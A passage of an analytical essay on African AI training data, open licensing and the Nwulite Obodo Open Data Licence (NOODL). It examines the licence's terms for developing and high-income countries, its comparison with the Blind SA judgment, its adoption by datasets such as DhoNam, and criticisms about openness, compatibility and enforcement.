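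Okorie offers fewer arguments to novelists and private newspapers, but she doesn't claim that a company may train on their work for free. She thinks that Nigerian law probably excludes commercial research, and that the Bill's factors would favour non-commercial researchers. She therefore disagrees with authors and publishers less than it first appears. The harder problem is that a company may use a dataset commercially after a university releases it. Okorie and Marivate admit that data can be hard to track once people have used it to train models.

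### The Carnegie article and the 2023 chapter

Okorie and Marivate's 2024 article for the Carnegie Endowment is also about African researchers' role in creating and sharing data. Their case studies are Masakhane, which has more than 2,000 researchers; Ghana NLP, whose translation app has thousands of users; and KenCorpus, a three-university collection of Kenyan language data with over 500,000 downloads. All three have grown by sharing their work openly. Ghana NLP also charges for access to some of its tools.

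The paper warns that openness has disadvantages for the people who supply the data. The MakerereNLP project collected free voice recordings for East African languages and released them under a licence that allowed commercial use, so a company could build a product from the recordings and sell it to the people who had donated their voices.

Okorie and Marivate recommend that funders encourage responsible data practices. They also suggest that copyright and privacy law may need reform, or that AI may need its own statute. Because legislation is slow, they think the quickest remedy is for people to change the terms of existing open licences themselves.

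Okorie's 2023 chapter "Beyond Intellectual Property Protection", in *Artificial Intelligence and the Law in Africa*, covers IP strategies, other than protection, for African AI. She cites it in the 2025 article to support the point that people need to understand the scope of copyright exceptions to use them.

Her support for exceptions is in some tension with her support for better licences. An exception that lets Marivate's group use SABC's news without permission could also let a foreign university use an African community's recordings of its own stories. The community's licence couldn't prevent this in Nigeria, where a term that limits an exception has no effect.

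## Unequal users and the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence

A team that releases a dataset usually chooses a standard open licence, which offers everyone the same terms of reuse. The best known come from Creative Commons. CC BY requires only attribution. CC BY-SA adds a share-alike condition, so anyone who shares an adapted version must use the same licence or a compatible one. Under CC0, the owner gives up all the rights that can be waived.

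In their 2025 article, Okorie and Omino argue that these licences are unfair when people use them for African datasets, by which they mean data about or from African people, languages, culture, resources or environments. They offer NOODL as an alternative. In *It's the NOODL License* (2025), Okorie traces the idea to her discussions with African NLP researchers, funders and legal scholars.

### The case against equal terms

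The argument starts from the fact that open licences give every user the same terms. The owner can choose conditions, such as attribution or a ban on commercial use, but a small research group at a Kenyan university gets the same ones as a multinational technology company.

These users differ greatly in what they can do with the data. Okorie and Omino point out that a well-resourced company can build a product while an African team is still writing its next funding proposal. They conclude that equal terms lead to unfair results because the licence does not account for differences that largely determine who benefits.

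That conclusion is the most disputable part. An African team can do as much with a CC BY dataset after an American company has downloaded it as before. Any harm to the team or the community must therefore come from something else the company does, such as taking the local market. Alek Tarkowski (2026), in *NOODL. An experiment in equitable data licensing*, explains how this could happen. The company combines the local data with other data, builds a better product and reaches African customers first, which leaves little room for a local competitor. This is plausible, but neither work measures how often it happens. If the foreign product were good and cheap, speakers of the language might gain even if local start-ups lost.

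Tarkowski is strategy director of Open Future, a European think tank. The report is the fullest outside assessment of NOODL, but it is not wholly independent. The Mozilla Foundation commissioned it, and Mozilla and Meta had both funded the work on the licence. Tarkowski also thanks Okorie and Omino for their help.

Okorie and Omino illustrate the harm with a story about four friends: a Setswana video-maker whose laptop keeps correcting her words into English, a linguist, a translator, and Masana, a data scientist with a start-up. They build a labelled corpus of 20 African languages with collaborators in five countries, using their own money and a grant. The funder releases the corpus under CC0. A global technology company soon turns it into a translation tool that local schools, community centres and Masana's start-up can't afford.

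This vignette illustrates how the harm could arise, but it isn't evidence that the harm has occurred. The authors drew on conversations with data scientists, linguists and start-ups between 2019 and 2024, and they don't identify a real corpus or company. The funder's role is realistic, though, because many funding agreements require CC0, as Omino said in a February 2025 talk, *Licensing African Datasets to ensure support for Research and AI*.

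In a second vignette, the makers of a Kenyan dataset of crop photographs look for a safer licence. A licence that forbids commercial use and adaptation would stop the technology company, but also stop anyone from improving the dataset. One that requires only attribution would let the company use the dataset. Okorie and Omino compare the choice to an Igbo proverb about a poor man's two knives, one blunt and the other missing its head.

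The team could use CC BY-NC, which allows adaptation but not commercial use, and sell separate licences to companies. This would be simpler than creating a new licence, but African start-ups would have to negotiate too, and people disagree about what "non-commercial" means. Still, the community would keep its bargaining power over large companies, and researchers already know CC BY-NC.

### The comparison with *Blind SA*

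Okorie and Omino find support in *Blind SA v Minister of Trade, Industry and Competition*, which South Africa's Constitutional Court decided in 2022. The case was about a requirement that people with visual and print disabilities get the copyright owner's permission before converting a book into a format they could read. The court held that the law could not apply this requirement as if all readers were "similarly situated, when they are not". It added that the state must sometimes treat some people more favourably to avoid discrimination.

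Okorie and Omino apply the same reasoning to licences. Users in Africa and users in rich countries are not similarly situated, so a fair licence should impose additional or different conditions on the users with more resources.

The comparison works better as a moral argument than as a legal one. The court was considering what the Constitution requires of the state when it legislates. A dataset's owner is normally a private party giving permission, and the passages Okorie and Omino quote do not oblige such an owner to vary the terms. But NOODL hardly depends on the judgment, because an owner who may refuse everybody can generally charge one group and not another. Omino replied "why can't you?" when a session chair asked whether a licence could distinguish between users by geography.

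The remedies also differ. In *Blind SA* the legal requirement was itself the barrier, so removing it gave disabled readers better access to books. CC BY doesn't keep African researchers from data, but they lack computers and money, and NOODL helps only if a richer user supplies some. It gives African users fewer rights than CC BY does, because they have to share alike and keep the data within developing countries. The case for the licence therefore depends almost entirely on whether richer users provide the benefits.

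### The terms of the licence

Omino says "Nwulite Obodo" means building or raising up the community. The licence covers both groups of users in one document. CIPIT's *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License* summarises it section by section.

A developing country is any country that the World Bank does not class as high-income. CIPIT reports that the licence defines a data recipient as a person or organisation that is both a citizen and a resident of such a country, although the term may also cover others. Okorie and Omino describe users more loosely as "in or from" Africa and developing nations. A Kenyan student living in London would fit their description but not the stricter definition. It is unclear how the definition would apply to an American company's subsidiary in Nairobi.

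Developing-country users may use, change and share the data within developing countries without paying. They must credit the contributors and release any adapted version under NOODL or a compatible licence. They must also check a recipient's location before sharing material outside developing countries.

"Adapted material" means material a user has derived from the data and modified in a way that requires the provider's permission. A relabelled dataset easily fits this definition, but it is less certain that a trained model does, and companies usually want the model.

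Users in high-income countries have the same sharing duties, but must also pay the provider or give it some other benefit before they use the data. Okorie and Omino's examples include access to computers and collaboration on equal terms. The provider chooses the benefit, and the licence sets no rate or minimum.

A user who breaks the terms loses the licence automatically but regains it by correcting the breach within 30 days. This is a mild penalty, because a company that used the data first and paid only after the community complained could probably carry on. If a country becomes high-income, the licence ends there, but users have a five-year grace period before they are liable for infringement.

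Some of these terms closely resemble those of an older Creative Commons licence, *Developing Nations 2.0* (text in ScanCode LicenseDB). That licence used the same World Bank test, gave users five years after a country changed status, and required anyone who put the work online to take reasonable steps to verify that recipients were in a developing country. It granted no rights in high-income countries, whereas NOODL allows use there in return for a benefit.

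Creative Commons withdrew the older DevNations licence in 2007, partly for lack of demand. It accounted for about 0.01% of the organisation's licences, according to Creative Commons' *Retiring standalone DevNations and one Sampling license* (2007). The organisation also objected on principle, partly because the licence did not give permission worldwide. NOODL partly meets that objection, but it could easily suffer from the same lack of demand.

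In the guidance that accompanies the licence, Okorie and Omino also provide an African Dataset Creation Split Sheet, a form on which contributors record what each of them did and agree on percentage shares at the outset. The idea comes from songwriters, who use split sheets to divide royalties. In a 2024 post for The IPKat, Okorie notes that the shares in a song must add up to 100%, and suggests that dataset communities could develop their own customs for dividing shares. The split sheet is a sensible idea to borrow from her earlier field, and it gives a community a basis for dividing any payment. But a speech dataset may have dozens of contributors, and agreeing on percentages for all of them could take a long time.

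### A Nairobi start-up, an American company and a Chinese company

Suppose that a Kenyan community releases recordings of its language under NOODL, and three companies want to use them to build a speech recogniser.

The Nairobi start-up can begin at once. It owes the community credit but no money. If it relabels the recordings and shares them, it must do so under NOODL or a compatible licence. The American company has to contact the community first, find out what benefit the community wants and provide that benefit.

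The Chinese company, however large, has the same terms as the start-up. Tarkowski pointed out in April 2026 that the duties on developed countries did not apply to China, which the World Bank then classed as upper-middle-income. China was not far below the threshold, and the Bank revises its list every July, so a provider should check the latest list. Even if China crossed the threshold, the grace period would exempt its companies from these duties for another five years.

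It is harder to say whether the Nairobi start-up may sell its recogniser in Kenya, because accounts of the licence differ. Okorie and Omino write that developing-country users may make commercial use of the data only outside Africa and developing nations. The limit is meant to keep them from selling a community products made from its own data. CIPIT describes the same limit, but Tarkowski, who discusses the legal text, finds no general restriction on commercial use. According to Omino's talk, African developers receive the data under CC0, other developing-country users receive it under a Creative Commons licence, and a large technology company has to negotiate. CC0 would let the start-up sell its product anywhere.

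Tarkowski is probably right about the wording. CIPIT cites numbered sections of the licence for most of the terms, but for the commercial limit it cites an explanatory document by the Data Science Law Lab, so the limit may exist only in the guidance. Because the conflict remains unsettled, a start-up that wants to sell at home should get the provider's written permission.

If the limit does apply, it is a serious flaw, because Masana's start-up could not sell a cheaper translation tool to the schools and community centres in the vignette. If a product also counted as adapted material, a start-up could distribute it only inside developing countries but sell it only outside them.

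### Adoption

Tarkowski's description of NOODL as one licence applied to one dataset is an undercount. The dataset is DhoNam, a collection of speech in Dholuo, a language that over four million people speak in Kenya and Tanzania. The Maseno Centre for Applied Artificial Intelligence in Kenya released it in December 2025. It contains about 51 hours of recordings of 59 adults reading sentences aloud, according to Mozilla Data Collective's *DhoNam* (2025).

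DhoNam is the best example of the process that Okorie and Omino want. People who worked on the dataset attended licensing workshops and chose NOODL themselves. Maseno University, which ran the project with Mozilla, had suggested that CC0 might not appeal to communities with a history of exploitation, since they would be giving their data to foreign companies for nothing.

Marivate's group had already adopted NOODL for *Mafoko*, its collection of South African terminology, in August 2025. In November the Institute of African Digital Humanities used it for Fulfulde folktales, hymns and riddles from Cameroon, which Catholic missionaries recorded in the 1970s, according to Mozilla Data Collective's *FUB-Narratives* (2025). The institute's NOODL datasets in Mozilla Data Collective's catalogue also include material in Bamun and Yezoum, and 2,154 lines translated from Mada into French. Amara Hub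 used the licence in January 2026 for over 350 clips from radio stations in northern Uganda.

That makes at least seven datasets from four organisations. Most of the datasets are small, and one of the organisations helped to draft the licence. But NOODL has spread beyond its first community without much publicity.

Several providers seem to like NOODL's principles more than its exact terms, and have added rules that don't fit the licence well. DhoNam's page forbids users to re-share the dataset, although a share-alike licence assumes that they may. It also says only that users in developed countries are "encouraged" to form partnerships that benefit the community, whereas the licence requires a benefit. The Fulfulde dataset's page forbids generative AI, modification and distribution without permission, which removes much of what NOODL allows. According to Mozilla Data Collective's *DataTrust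 Africa* (2026), the original Ugandan audio still belongs to the broadcasters, so users need to know whether Amara Hub had permission to license the clips.

Other projects with the same concerns have chosen different licences. *Swivuriso* (2025), which describes a multilingual South African speech dataset, praises NOODL as an example of newer thinking about licences, but the project chose CC BY 4.0 to promote open access.

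Lelapa AI, an African research lab, took inspiration from NOODL for its Esethu licence but limited the easier terms to Africa. This excludes Chinese companies, which get those terms under NOODL. It also excludes universities in Bangladesh and Bolivia, even though they may have as little computing power as one in Kenya.

### Criticisms and replies

Lelapa's choice reflects a wider disagreement about how to classify users. Okorie and Omino's argument is about money and computing power, but the licence sorts people by country. A wealthy Chinese company pays nothing, while a student with an old laptop in Portugal apparently owes a benefit. They accept that classifying users by geography and economic status is only one option, and suggest that different sectors might need different rules. The World Bank's list is useful because anyone can look up a country. A test based on a company's revenue,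 with an exemption for non-commercial research, would match their argument better, but providers would find it harder to check.

Some advocates of openness objected that NOODL might enclose the commons, restricting knowledge everyone should be free to use. Tarkowski replies that the licence is not proprietary, and that Creative Commons itself offers licences that forbid commercial use or adaptation. Omino says that communities want to share, but that openness in its present form harms them.

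These are fair replies, but "open" is still a generous description of NOODL. Okorie and Omino say that a licence with extra obligations can be open as long as it permits some access and use, but many ordinary commercial licences would also meet that test. ScanCode LicenseDB classes the similar Developing Nations licence as "Proprietary Free". The label matters because a grant agreement may require an open licence, and a funder could decide that NOODL doesn't qualify. Okorie and Omino would prefer funders to let grantees choose.

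Adding another licence also makes datasets harder to combine. van Gassen (2026), in *Open but Incompatible*, audited the licences of more than twenty families of African-language corpora and found that teams rarely apply the compatibility rules. Under those rules, nobody can publish a dataset that merges CC BY-SA material with CC BY-NC material. NOODL probably adds to the problem, because CC BY-SA requires the merged dataset to be free for everyone on the same terms, while NOODL requires some users to give a benefit first. This is a real disadvantage for languages with so little data that researchers need to pool all of it. Okorie and Omino acknowledge the risk of confusion but don't think it justifies leaving the unfairness in place. They recommend better guidance and tools that check whether licences are compatible.

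Enforcement is a more serious weakness. Okorie and Omino admit that once a dataset is public, its owners may be unable to trace people who break the terms, let alone act against them. They propose that governments set and enforce a standard for how AI developers use other people's data. No such standard protects NOODL's users yet, and a Kenyan community could rarely afford to sue an American company.

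Mozilla Data Collective, which hosts most of the NOODL datasets, authenticates the people who download data and binds them by contract. According to the Mozilla Foundation, it also has a process in which the uploader must approve a request before the download starts. This gives a community a chance to ask for a benefit before it releases the data. These measures offer much less protection once the data has left the platform, because a company could train a model on a leaked copy without anybody noticing. *Mafoko* is also available on GitHub and Hugging Face, two widely used sites for sharing code and data, so its makers can't rely on Mozilla's checks alone.

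Even an honest company may not know what it owes. Okorie and Omino left the benefit open so that each community could decide what it needed, and discussing it is supposed to make the community visible to the company. DhoNam's page gives examples, including scholarships, translation software and support for projects that create jobs, but no amounts. Without amounts, a company can't budget for the benefit and may choose a CC BY dataset instead. Tarkowski also thinks the benefit-sharing terms need more development and examples. Nobody seems to have reported a benefit that a company has provided under the licence.

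Okorie and Omino recommend standard exchange conditions as a next step. Mozilla plans to let uploaders set a price for access and keep the whole licence fee, while charging the downloader a separate 5%. With a published price, an American company would know what it had to pay before it started work. It would also have less reason to talk to the community, because the transaction would be an ordinary purchase.
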